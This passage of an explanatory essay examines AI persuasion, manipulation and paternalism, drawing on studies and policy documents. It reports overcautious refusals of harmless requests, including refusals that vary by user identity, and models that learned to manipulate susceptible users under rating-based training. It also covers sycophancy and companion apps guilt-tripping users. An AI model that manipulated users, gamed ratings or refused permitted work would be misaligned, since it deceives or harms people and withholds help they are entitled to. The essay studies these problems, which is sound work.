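The same approach can also spread conspiracy theories. In experiments that Costello and others published in 2026, about 2,700 Americans discussed a theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for it or against it. GPT-4o raised belief in the theories about as effectively as it lowered belief. A later conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the effect. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information, which requires no view about why people believe in conspiracies, made it much less able to promote the theories.

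Models can also mislead people who have money at stake. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people earned money for correct answers in a quiz while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person tried to steer them towards a particular answer. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. This is how often people gave the answer the persuader wanted:

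| | Claude | Paid humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Persuader argued for the right answer** | 89% | 85% |
| **Persuader argued for the wrong answer** | 46% | 35% |

The figures for right answers include people who would have answered correctly anyway, so they overstate how much either persuader helped. Claude's advantage was larger when it was misleading people, which the researchers link to its more confident language. But its influence faded during the quiz, while the human persuaders' influence did not. People may have noticed that some of Claude's confident advice was wrong.

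### When a model is rewarded for pleasing people

In most of these trials, researchers told a model to persuade people. A model can also learn to manipulate users without being asked, if developers train it on users' ratings. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained small open models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful replies. The models learned to give those users harmful replies. In one conversation, a model told a recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through the working week.

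Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible in this way, the models learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else. A simple example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose every user gives an honest reply a rating of 0.5. Susceptible users give a manipulative reply a 1, and everyone else gives it a 0. The average ratings are then:

| | Average rating |
|---|---|
| **Always honest** | 0.50 |
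| **Always manipulative** | 0.02 |
| **Manipulative only with susceptible users** | 0.51 |

A model that can tell users apart gets a slightly higher rating by manipulating a few of them than by being honest with everyone, and training rewards even a slight improvement. Without that ability, it gets its highest rating by being honest with everyone. The model doesn't have to be certain who is susceptible. With these numbers, manipulation raises its rating whenever more than half of the people it picks out are susceptible.

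This behaviour is also hard to catch. If a developer checked 100 random conversations, on average only two would involve a susceptible user, and there would be a 13% chance that none did. To prevent it, Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using another model to filter out bad replies. Both helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others.

Real users are less predictable than simulated ones, and developers don't usually train models on users' ratings alone. Still, a milder version of the problem has occurred in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered people too much, and later said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The update seems to have flattered users in general, so it isn't evidence that the model singled out susceptible people.

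A developer who wants to detect such targeting should test the same request from different kinds of user and compare the responses. An average score would hide the problem if a model gave sound advice about drugs to most people but not to those who sound lonely or desperate for approval.

### Companion apps that don't let people leave

An app needs hardly any information about a user's motives to exploit them. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) studied how AI companion apps, which offer friendship or romance, respond when a user says goodbye. They examined 1,200 farewells across six popular apps and counted attempts to keep the user from leaving in more than a third of them. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving, and others hinted at something the user would miss.

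Most people find it rude to walk away while someone is still talking, and many want to know what they were about to hear. A companion app can exploit both motives without learning anything about the user. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, replies that exploited these motives increased users' activity in the app after they said goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed because they were curious or because they were annoyed and wanted to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves.

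The tactic fails the test. If the app explained, "I said I'd be lonely because people who feel guilty stay longer," the user would have no reason to stay. The tactic can also harm the company, because people who noticed the manipulation were more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others. But a company that measures only how long people stay would count the tactic as a success.

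One of the six apps, a wellness app called Flourish, used none of these tactics, so a companion app can work without them, for example by saying that it enjoyed the conversation and letting the user leave.

### Does it help to confront people with their motives?

An assistant can avoid manipulating someone by telling them what it thinks their motive is, but people often resist being confronted. In 1993, the psychologists William Miller, Gayle Benefield and Scott Tonigan offered 42 problem drinkers a two-session check-up on their drinking. Some saw a counsellor who confronted them, others saw one who mainly listened and tried to understand them, and a third group had to wait for their check-up.

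Clients resisted the confrontational counsellors more, and those who resisted more were doing worse a year later. Clients whose counsellors had confronted them more were also drinking more (a correlation of 0.65). But clients who were determined to keep drinking may have provoked more confrontation, so the confrontation may not have caused the drinking. The two styles didn't differ significantly in their overall effect on drinking, though the study had so few people that it could easily have missed a difference.

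Larger experiments suggest that listening without judgment can change people's minds. In a 2020 paper, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reported three field experiments in which 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 American voters about unauthorized immigrants or transgender people. In the first, some canvassers only gave arguments, which had no effect. Others also listened to voters' experiences without judging them and shared stories in return. This reduced hostile attitudes slightly (by 0.08 standard deviations), and the effect lasted at least four months.

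It is unclear whether deep canvassing, which combines listening with sharing personal experiences, works when an assistant does it. In a large British trial, Hackenburg and colleagues told some models to use the method, and these were less persuasive than models told to be as persuasive as possible. A model has no experiences of its own to share, so it would have to make them up or leave out that half of the method. The trial measured most opinions right after the conversation. It covered a wide range of policies, but listening may matter more when the subject is a prejudice or a habit that people feel they have to defend.

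None of these studies tested what happens when an assistant names a user's hidden motive, but they offer little reason for the assistant to tell the woman considering the public speaking course, "You just want your colleagues to admire you." Even though that is partly true, she would probably defend herself, and the conversation would no longer be about the course. The assistant could instead ask what she hopes will be different at work afterwards. If she brings up recognition, they can discuss openly whether the course is a good way to get it. If she talks only about her nerves before presentations, the assistant can help her with those without mentioning its guess about her colleagues.

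## When does suspicion or worry about users become paternalism?

Worry about a user becomes paternalism when an assistant steers a competent adult, or withholds an answer from them, without specific evidence that they are in trouble. Suspicion that a user means to harm others is different in principle, because refusing to help a poisoner protects somebody else. But both worry and suspicion can leave an adult without an answer to an ordinary question.

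A user who asks "How much paracetamol is dangerous?" may have a feverish child, or may have a toothache and have just noticed that their cold medicine also contains paracetamol. An assistant that presumes bad intent would treat them as a possible poisoner, and one that presumes fragility would treat them as possibly suicidal. Each presumption will sometimes be right, so a developer needs to know how often, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

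### Most flagged requests are harmless

Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is ill-meant, and a filter flags 90% of the ill-meant requests and 5% of the rest. These figures are invented, but a filter like this sounds accurate. Out of 100,000 requests, it would flag the following:

| | Ill-meant | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| **Not flagged** | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |

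Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged requests, about 1.8%, are ill-meant. For most of its flags to be right, the filter would have to flag fewer than 1 in 1,100 harmless requests instead of 1 in 20.

Refusing every flagged request can still be the right policy if the possible harm is severe. With these numbers, the assistant turns away about 55 harmless users for each one who means harm, so the policy is worthwhile if refusing an ill-meant request prevents more than 55 times as much harm as a needless refusal causes. Refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent easily meets that condition, but refusing to give the maximum daily dose of paracetamol doesn't, because anyone can read it on the packet.

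An assistant that refuses for this reason has no grounds to sound suspicious, since the user is almost certainly innocent. It can say it doesn't give these instructions to anyone.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

Recent models rarely refuse the harmless questions in older tests, but they still refuse many in newer ones. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Jordan gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google several sets of prompts that look unsafe but aren't. On FalseReject, a set from 2025, the models refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of the prompts. These prompts are designed to sound dangerous, so the rate in everyday use must be far lower.

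On another test set, OR-Bench-Hard, most of Claude Opus 5's needless refusals came from a request-screening classifier separate from the model, so training Claude to think better of its users wouldn't prevent those refusals.

Nor does a model that refuses more harmless requests necessarily refuse more harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of mistake in 21 open models and found almost no correlation between them (−0.03). With only 21 models, a moderate correlation in either direction is still possible, but some models were clearly worse than others on both counts:

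| | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen-2.5-7B** | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| **Llama-3-8B** | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| **DeepSeek-R1-7B** | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| **Airavata-7B** | 40.70% | 11.70% |

These models are small and mostly old. Llama-3-8B refused to help someone create a website for debatable content focused on freedom of speech. It also refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, because its reply might seem discriminatory. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that such models react to risky-sounding words without reasoning about intent. If so, the models refused without judging these users' motives, cynically or otherwise.

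### Different users, different answers

A filter that is usually wrong about the people it flags is also unfair if it flags some groups more than others. Two studies from 2024 found unequal treatment in the models of that time. In one of them, *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) gave GPT-3.5 a short introduction from an invented user, followed by a request. GPT-3.5 refused requests for conservative positions 76% of the time when the user was liberal and 44% when the user was conservative. It refused requests for liberal positions 40% of the time for liberal users and 68% for conservative users.

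When users asked for forbidden information, GPT-3.5 refused women more often than men and younger people more often than older ones. Fans of some American football teams, including the Los Angeles Chargers, also got more refusals. ChatGPT had written the users' introductions, so they probably resembled stereotypes more than real users.

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested Claude 3 Opus on harmless multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Claude declined to answer almost 11% of the time when a biography described a less educated user who wasn't a native English speaker, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. It told one such user that a question seemed outside their experience in their small village, and that it didn't want to mislead them. This was paternalism in the strict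 sense, because Claude correctly answered the same questions for other users. About 44% of its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking, and some imitated broken English.

Later tests still find differences, though not always the expected ones. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) had two open models complete sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. The models refused more often when the user said in standard English that he was a Black man, but almost never when the instruction was in African American or Singaporean English and didn't mention the user's identity. The dialect instructions also produced text slightly closer to the original, though more negative. The models therefore seem to have reacted to the stated identity and not to every sign of who the user was. The researchers wrote the dialect instructions themselves,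 so real speakers might get different results.

A label can also make models refuse less often. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) found that models were more permissive with humour requests from blind people and janitors, but stricter when a straight speaker's joke was about bisexual people. A speaker's identity can change what a joke means, so some difference in treatment may be reasonable, but it is harder to defend for a task unrelated to identity.

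Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, tested such tasks. Models acted as agents on 176 multi-step tasks, first with no information about the user. They then did the same tasks with a biography saying that the user coordinated projects, read, watched films and sometimes travelled. A third version added the sentence "I have a mental health condition." These are the refusal rates for the harmless tasks:

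| | No biography | Ordinary biography | Biography and mental health condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |

More than half of the increase for Opus came from the ordinary biography, which gave it no reason to refuse anything. The mental health sentence had a modest extra effect across models, which was not always statistically significant. In a smaller test, mentioning a physical disability or a chronic illness didn't consistently have the same effect.

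Yildirim can't say why the sentence increased refusals. The models may associate mental illness with danger, or they may refuse in order to protect users they classify as vulnerable. Either way, they refuse a user who wanted an ordinary task done.

### Judging the answer instead of the asker

If an assistant considered only how its answer could be used, it wouldn't matter which football team the user supported. OpenAI moved in this direction in August 2025, when it trained GPT-5 with a method it calls "safe completions". *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that earlier training taught models either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend.

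A change of wording could fool a model trained to either answer in full or refuse. OpenAI's o3 gave full electrical details for setting off a firework charge from a distance when a user asked in technical language, but refused when a blunter message asked for the same details. Neither message showed who was asking. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* points out that the person could be preparing a Fourth of July display, doing a school project or building explosives.

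The new method gives each reply two scores from 0 to 1. The safety score, s, measures how well the reply keeps to OpenAI's policy, and more serious violations lower it more. The helpfulness score, h, is high if the reply does what the user asked or offers good alternatives. The model's reward is h × s. With some invented scores for the fireworks question, the method works like this:

| | h | s | Reward |
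|---|---|---|---|
| **Full instructions** | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| **"I can't help with that"** | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| **General advice and safe alternatives** | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

A full answer to a harmless question would have a safety score of 1 and earn the highest reward, so holding back would not increase the reward.

OpenAI also changed its policy on questions about crime. The main test is now whether an answer would make harm materially easier, so a model can give an overview of how car thieves work but not detailed instructions. Stated intent still matters: a model should refuse someone who says they want to blow up a building, even if they ask only for general information.

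In a controlled comparison on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, Yuan and colleagues found that the new method made replies to ambiguous requests safer and was about as safe as the old one on other requests. Among safe replies, it also made those to apparently malicious requests more helpful, by over one point on a four-point scale. These replies offered permitted information or alternatives, and some of the users probably meant no harm, so the increase is less alarming than it sounds.

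This method gives users the same information whatever their intentions, so they don't have to prove that they mean well. GPT-5's reply to the fireworks question gave no figures, so a licensed professional would have to get them from the manufacturer. This is inconvenient, but the reply doesn't accuse the professional of anything.

A model can misjudge how much an answer would help someone do harm. When a user asked GPT-5.2 Instant for help with trajectory calculations for long-distance archery, it said it couldn't help anyone hit a real target at long range and offered to use fictional numbers instead. Archers routinely aim at real targets, and the calculation would add very little to what a dangerous person could already do with a bow.

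### "Stop. Take a breath"

When OpenAI released a new model on 3 March 2026, it used the archery reply as an example of what it wanted to fix. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026) acknowledged that the previous model sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely, and that it could seem overbearing or make "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". It said the new model would use fewer phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath."

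According to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor*, people on Reddit complained that ChatGPT "infantilized" them by assuming they were panicking when they only wanted information. One user remarked that telling people to calm down has never worked. Some users cancelled their subscriptions.

OpenAI illustrated the change with the question "why can't i find love in san francisco". GPT-5.2 Instant began by telling the user that they weren't broken. GPT-5.3 Instant left that out but still told them that they might not be the problem and that this was "not a personal failure". It also listed what they tended to want from relationships and mentioned their upcoming move to New York, presumably drawing on earlier conversations. In this example, at least, OpenAI removed an irritating opening but mostly left the habit of guessing at the user's feelings.

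Some users remained unhappy with the new model. The forum post *GPT-5.3 Instant — Sycophantic Contradiction* says the model should admit that it might have misunderstood, then present its concern as a possibility instead of a conclusion.

Other assistants besides ChatGPT also reassure people excessively. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) compared advice from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro with replies that Reddit communities had favoured, in 1,280 situations. Another model classified each reply by the role the adviser took. Between 91.3% and 99.8% of the models' replies took the reassuring "Healer" role, compared with 46.2% of the human ones. Human advisers more often challenged the person asking or gave practical help. The models may have been trying to please users rather than protect them, but in either case, someone who wants to know how to get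 a deposit back doesn't need reassurance.

### The case for worrying

Developers have good reasons to worry about some users. Li and colleagues mention a person who died by suicide after a chatbot suggested it. *Please Reach Out* (Benson, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites reports linking general-purpose models to worse delusions and a higher risk of suicide. OpenAI faced seven lawsuits over psychological harm in 2025, according to *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026). Lawsuits contain only allegations, but the transcripts described earlier show chatbots encouraging delusions over hundreds of messages.

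Even a rare problem affects many people when a product is widely used. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of users send messages that suggest psychosis or mania, which would be 70,000 people out of every 100 million. In *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that this estimate is at least ten times too low, given how common these conditions are.

The earlier calculation applies here too. Suppose a filter detects 90% of these users and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Out of 100,000 users, it would flag:

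| Share of users affected | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.07%** | 63 | 4,997 | 1.2% |
| **0.7%** | 630 | 4,965 | 11% |

Even on the higher estimate, about nine in ten of the people flagged would not be psychotic or manic. An assistant that warned everyone flagged that they seemed to be losing touch with reality would insult many people who didn't need the warning.

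Refusing to discuss distress at all isn't a safe alternative. Benson and colleagues cite a clinical trial in which Therabot, a chatbot built for mental health support, helped people with depression. People may also tell a chatbot things they would be ashamed to tell a therapist. General-purpose assistants may not help as much as Therabot did, but some of their users have nobody else to talk to when they are distressed.

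### Reminders in Claude's long conversations

In 2025, users saw from Claude's visible reasoning that it was receiving a reminder partway through long conversations, with extra instructions that included looking for signs of mental illness. UX Magazine's *The Long Conversation Problem* said the reminder treated long use as inherently suspicious, and compared it to a restaurant manager telling a waiter over an intercom to stop being friendly to a customer who had stayed too long.

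Requiring Claude to evaluate users' ideas critically, which the article also objected to, isn't paternalistic. A user who has spent four hours on a business plan may not enjoy hearing that it loses money, but an honest adviser would tell them.

The instruction about mental illness is more reasonable than the complaint suggests. Codependent AI's *The Truth About Long Conversation Reminders*, a personal blog, quotes similar wording from a leaked system prompt for Claude Opus 4.6. If Claude notices signs that someone is unknowingly experiencing symptoms such as mania or psychosis, it should avoid reinforcing the person's beliefs and share its concerns with them. An assistant that follows this exactly is vigilant rather than cynical, because it needs evidence before it acts.

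Repeating the instruction may lead a model to find signs that aren't there. The known delusional conversations were very long, so length is a reason to pay attention. But novelists and programmers have long conversations too, so length alone isn't a reason to say anything. The model would have reason to speak if the user claimed to have secretly decoded messages from their television.

Milder worry can be just as misplaced. Noqta (2026) reports that Claude told people to drink water and sleep, sometimes at 8:30 in the morning. An Anthropic employee, Sam McAllister, called this "a bit of a character tic" and said the company hoped to fix it. Noqta blames Claude's wellbeing instructions and the reminders, though this is only its explanation. Telling someone to sleep at that hour does little harm, but it shows them that the concern isn't based on anything they said.

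### Guessing who is under 18

Giving a 13-year-old extra protection isn't paternalism as defined here, because children aren't fully competent to make every choice for themselves. But an assistant that protects children has to guess who is a child, so it will treat some adults as children.

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) describes a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 from their stated age, how long the account has existed, when they are usually active and how their use changes over time. If the model classifies a user as probably under 18, ChatGPT limits content such as graphic violence, romantic role play and depictions of self-harm. ChatGPT also applies these limits when the estimate is uncertain, as OpenAI had planned in *Building towards age prediction*.

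TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that ChatGPT soon placed some adults in its teenage version. They can restore full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification company, but some objected that this invaded their privacy. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that predictions can change, so ChatGPT may later move someone from the adult version to the teenage one.

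OpenAI hasn't said how often its age-prediction system mistakes adults for teenagers, but a far smaller share of its flags should be wrong than with a filter for poisoners, because teenagers are much more common. If 10% of users were under 18 and the system flagged 90% of them and 5% of adults, a third of the people it restricted would be adults. Restricting everyone whose age was uncertain would raise that share.

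The system has one advantage over an assistant's unspoken suspicion, which is that OpenAI tells people when it moves their account to the teenage version, so they can challenge the decision. A user who gets a vague answer because a model has privately judged them unstable may never learn why.

### Which signals justify stepping in

If an assistant fails to recognize that a user is about to kill themselves, the user may die, whereas a needless question usually causes only brief irritation. This difference is a good argument for asking, a weaker one for refusing to answer, and a still weaker one for calling the police.

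The rule for when to trust a stranger in the trust game works here too. If stepping in has a benefit b when the user is in danger and a cost c when they aren't, it is worthwhile on average when the chance of danger is above c / (b + c). Suppose, for simplicity, that each response has a benefit of 100 when someone needs it:

| | Cost if needless | Worthwhile if the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|---|
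| **Answering, then asking if everyone is all right** | 1 | 1% |
| **Withholding the answer** | 25 | 20% |
| **Calling the police** | 300 | 75% |

The values assigned to these harms are invented, but their order is realistic. OpenAI's earlier plan for teenagers mentioned involving law enforcement in rare cases of acute distress, and a mistaken police visit could be frightening or dangerous. Small harms also add up. If an assistant asks everybody whether they are all right, people may stop reading the question or stop mentioning anything sad.

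The paracetamol question needs only the first response. The assistant can give the maximum dose, explain that too much can damage the liver before the person feels ill, and say that anyone who may have taken too much should get medical help immediately. This helps the parent and the person with toothache, and it could save the life of someone who has already taken an overdose. But if the user wrote ten minutes earlier that they didn't want to wake up tomorrow, the assistant should ask directly whether they are thinking of suicide and help them reach someone now.

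Mental health first aid guidelines, which teach ordinary people how to help others in distress, give more general criteria. Benson and colleagues suggest that these suit assistants better than therapists' standards do. Under the guidelines, someone may need professional help if their symptoms last a long time or disrupt daily life, and needs it urgently if they have suicidal thoughts. A first aider shouldn't diagnose anyone or overwhelm them with information.

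Benson and colleagues tested eight models on 840 statements about 42 symptoms of depression and anxiety, each at four levels of severity from none to severe. The models recommended professional help or a helpline much more often for the mildest symptoms than for no symptoms, but some hardly distinguished between mild and severe ones. All eight recommended help even when a user said only, "My energy levels have not changed much." The models suggested a diagnosis in 23.5% of a sample of the replies.

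The same models could also recommend help too rarely. When told to play a fictional character, most recommended it less than half as often, and the rates fell significantly even for severe symptoms. An earlier message describing signs of depression or anxiety should have led to more recommendations, but it significantly increased them in only two cases and reduced them in one. The models did nearly always recommend some kind of help when a statement suggested suicidal thoughts.

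Even when models gave a helpline number, they tended to put it about two thirds of the way through the reply. Gemma-3-12B wrote an average of 885 words before the number, and someone in a crisis may not read that far.

The signals that justify stepping in are therefore what the user has said about their own situation or plans, such as an intention to hurt somebody, thoughts of suicide, weeks without proper sleep, or a strange belief they are about to act on. A diagnosis, a dangerous-sounding topic or a long conversation can be a reason to read more carefully, but none of them alone justifies stepping in. A user's dialect or education is not a reason even to read more carefully.

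The hardest cases are those in which someone clearly needs help but doesn't want it. When Benson and colleagues put "Don't try to help me" before some of the statements, most models recommended help less often. The first-aid guidelines say to offer help gently anyway. Giving the user a phone number isn't paternalism, because they can ignore it, but it would be paternalistic for the assistant to refuse to talk about anything else until the user promised to call.

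## How should an assistant's character treat people's motives?

An assistant should start from good faith. It should analyse a person's motives when that person asks, and otherwise raise them only when the right answer depends on them. AI companies publish documents on how their models should treat people, and the best known also start from good faith. It is harder to decide what an assistant should do when it suspects that a user's stated reason isn't the real one.

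### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI published a first draft of its rules for models with *Introducing the Model Spec* (May 2024). Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists the defaults, which included assuming best intentions and not trying to change anyone's mind. Mowshowitz objected to the second, because good information often changes minds and an adviser should be glad when it does. OpenAI later narrowed that rule. The version announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) tells models not to steer users in pursuit of the model's own agenda, but still lets models disagree with users.

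That October, OpenAI (2025) explained what good faith means. A model should assume that users mean well and want roughly what an average, reasonable person wants. Unless it has evidence to the contrary, it should also assume that they have a weak preference for kindness, truth and human flourishing. The exception for contrary evidence lets a model abandon its charitable starting point, unlike the model whose fixed trust led it to keep sending money to an exploitative partner.

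OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says, for example, that a model asked for a tobacco company's business plan should write it without first asking the user to justify the business. OpenAI argues that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or intent, and that if OpenAI trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be deciding moral questions on everyone's behalf.

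A model acting in good faith could still end up flattering users if it guessed which opinions they would enjoy hearing. OpenAI therefore made objectivity a default that users can change only by asking explicitly. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, under the October 2026 revision, a model may argue for one side on request but shouldn't infer that request from a guess about what the user wants to hear.

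The same revision addresses hidden motives more directly than the earlier rules did. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism. OpenAI also doesn't want models to follow instructions only literally or to chase immediate approval. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of their eventual decision as one they have already made.

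This rule works well for people who would change their minds after a moment's thought, but less well for those who would think it over and repeat the same comfortable story. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the document.

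### Claude's character

Anthropic relies more on character than on rules to guide Claude. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced a document that describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and explains why. Anthropic uses the document in training but warns that Claude won't always live up to it.

Claude's constitution lists "assuming bad intent on thin evidence" among the faults of an overcautious assistant. It suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and choose the best reply for the whole group. Claude can then answer a question about paracetamol without deciding what kind of person asked it. The method is less useful late in a long conversation, when Claude knows a lot about the particular user.

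Anthropic also wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Amanda Askell, the philosopher who leads its work on Claude's character, illustrated this in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. She described a traveller who meets people with very different values, nearly all of whom come to regard the traveller as a good person. The traveller doesn't pander to them by adopting their opinions.

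A narrow rule may teach a model something broader than its developer intended, which is one reason to prefer character to rules. The constitution gives the example of a rule to recommend professional help whenever emotional topics come up. A model trained to follow this rule even when doing so doesn't help the person might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. Researchers at Anthropic have argued more generally that an assistant's behaviour depends largely on the traits of the persona that training gives it. Consistent with this, Kumar and colleagues found that documents about exploitative users made their model suspicious even of people with harmless requests.

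The drawback is that outsiders can check a rule more easily than a virtue. A model that refuses to write the tobacco plan has plainly broken OpenAI's rule, but it is much harder to tell whether a gentle reply to a self-deceived user was diplomatically honest or cowardly.

### The case for candour

If Simler and Hanson are right that people hide many of their motives from themselves, a kind adviser who believes everything they say will sometimes help them pursue the wrong goal. Suppose a man says he wants to open a restaurant because he loves cooking, but nearly everything he tells the assistant is about the opening night and who will come. The assistant helps him with menus and leases. Two years later he spends his days on payroll and broken refrigerators, and the people he wanted to impress have stopped coming.

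People who are deceiving themselves can't ask to be corrected, so an adviser who waits to be asked may never speak up. People value old friends partly because they will tell someone who says he wants a restaurant that he really wants a party. On this view, an assistant that keeps quiet out of politeness isn't showing respect, because it leaves the person alone with the mistake.

People have limited insight into their reasons. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right, and 12% chose the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

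But the same paper also gives candid advisers reason to doubt their own guesses about people's motives. In other experiments, Nisbett and Wilson found that people's explanations of their own behaviour closely resembled the guesses of outsiders who had only read about the situation. Both groups seemed to be using common ideas about why people do things. A language model has learned from a great many of these ideas, so it can easily produce a convincing but wrong motive.

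The assistant can give the man most of the benefit without diagnosing his motive. It can describe what restaurant owners do all day and suggest that he spend a month working for one. If he has abandoned three earlier businesses soon after they opened, it can mention that too, because he can check it against his own memory. Telling him "you want a party" is less useful because he has no such way to check it and can only accept or resent it.

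### Human control first

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its future models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page code is meant to guide development from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts in Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the code ranks human control above finishing a task, and a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

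These rules are about who is in charge, but they also limit what a model can do with a theory about its user. An assistant that was sure the man didn't really want a restaurant wouldn't be allowed to quietly delay his lease application. Similarly, when a user has fallen out with a colleague, OpenAI lets the model suggest how to approach the colleague but forbids it to message them on its own initiative.

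The best argument for this approach is that developers can't reliably tell when a model has guessed someone's motives correctly, so they should limit the damage a wrong guess can do. Still, an assistant that never disobeys can flatter people or treat them coldly. "Human control" also doesn't specify which people should have control. If a company tells an obedient assistant to exploit customers' insecurities, it will do so.

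### Can anyone understand people without charity?

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in the 1970s that some charity is unavoidable when interpreting people. Suppose you see a ketch and your companion calls it a yawl, a similar two-masted boat with its smaller mast further back. He may have misjudged where the mast is, or he may use the word differently from you. To work out what he means, you have to assume something about what he believes, and vice versa. Davidson concluded that you can't begin to interpret people unless you assume that most of their beliefs are true and consistent with each other.

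Armstrong and Mindermann's result has the same shape, since nobody can infer goals from behaviour without first assuming something about people's competence.

Davidson's principle of charity mainly concerns whether people are right and consistent, and a swindler can be both. His argument therefore gives more support to OpenAI's assumption that users are broadly reasonable than to its assumption that they mean well. The second assumption needs evidence about how people behave, such as the results of the trust games.

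Davidson also wrote about self-deception, which he thought was possible only in a mostly rational mind. A cynic can accept all this and still say the man is wrong about why he wants a restaurant. But the cynic can't treat everything the man says about himself as a cover story, because then no evidence would be left for choosing one hidden motive over another.

### Explaining a belief instead of answering it

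C. S. Lewis used "Bulverism" to mean assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining why they made the mistake. Its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver, learned it at age five, when he heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third and his mother reply that he only said so because he was a man.

Lewis's remedy was to settle first whether the belief is true. If he claims to have a large bank balance and you suspect wishful thinking, you can't find out whether he's right by studying his psychology. You have to add up the figures, and it makes sense to ask what misled him only if his claim turns out to be wrong.

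Lewis's rule works for arguments, which contain the reasons for their conclusions. It works less well for testimony, where the listener relies on the speaker and often has no way to verify the claim. A patient can't check a surgeon's opinion that she needs an operation, so it matters that the surgeon earns more by operating. Even then, the fee is not evidence that the operation is unnecessary.

Many requests contain both arguments and factual claims. A user might ask an assistant to assess a landlord's letter arguing that a rent increase is legal. The assistant should check the legal argument itself, and would be Bulverising if it began with the landlord's greed. But if the letter also says that similar flats nearby cost more, the landlord's financial interest is a good reason to look up those rents.

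### Managing people instead of reasoning with them

In his 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*, P. F. Strawson contrasted two ways of regarding someone. We usually treat people as participants in a relationship, so we argue with them, thank them and resent what they do to us. We can also take what he called the objective attitude, and see a person as someone to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". Strawson thought you could talk to and even negotiate with someone you saw only this way, but you couldn't reason with them.

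An assistant that thinks a person wants validation and chooses its words for their effect has taken the objective attitude, even if everything it says is warm. This helps explain why flattery and being told to take a breath can feel insulting in much the same way. In both cases, the user asked a question and the assistant responded by trying to manage their state of mind.

But Strawson didn't think the objective attitude was always wrong. He said we sometimes adopt it towards ordinary people, for instance to escape the strain of involvement. It can also be considerate. Someone who sees that their partner is exhausted may put off an argument until the morning, and the partner would probably thank them for it.

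Developers have to think about millions of users statistically to decide, for example, how often a safety filter should interrupt. The assistant can still reason with each user once the conversation starts, just as doctors ask patients what they want even though the hospital plans its beds using averages.

### Wronging people by what one believes

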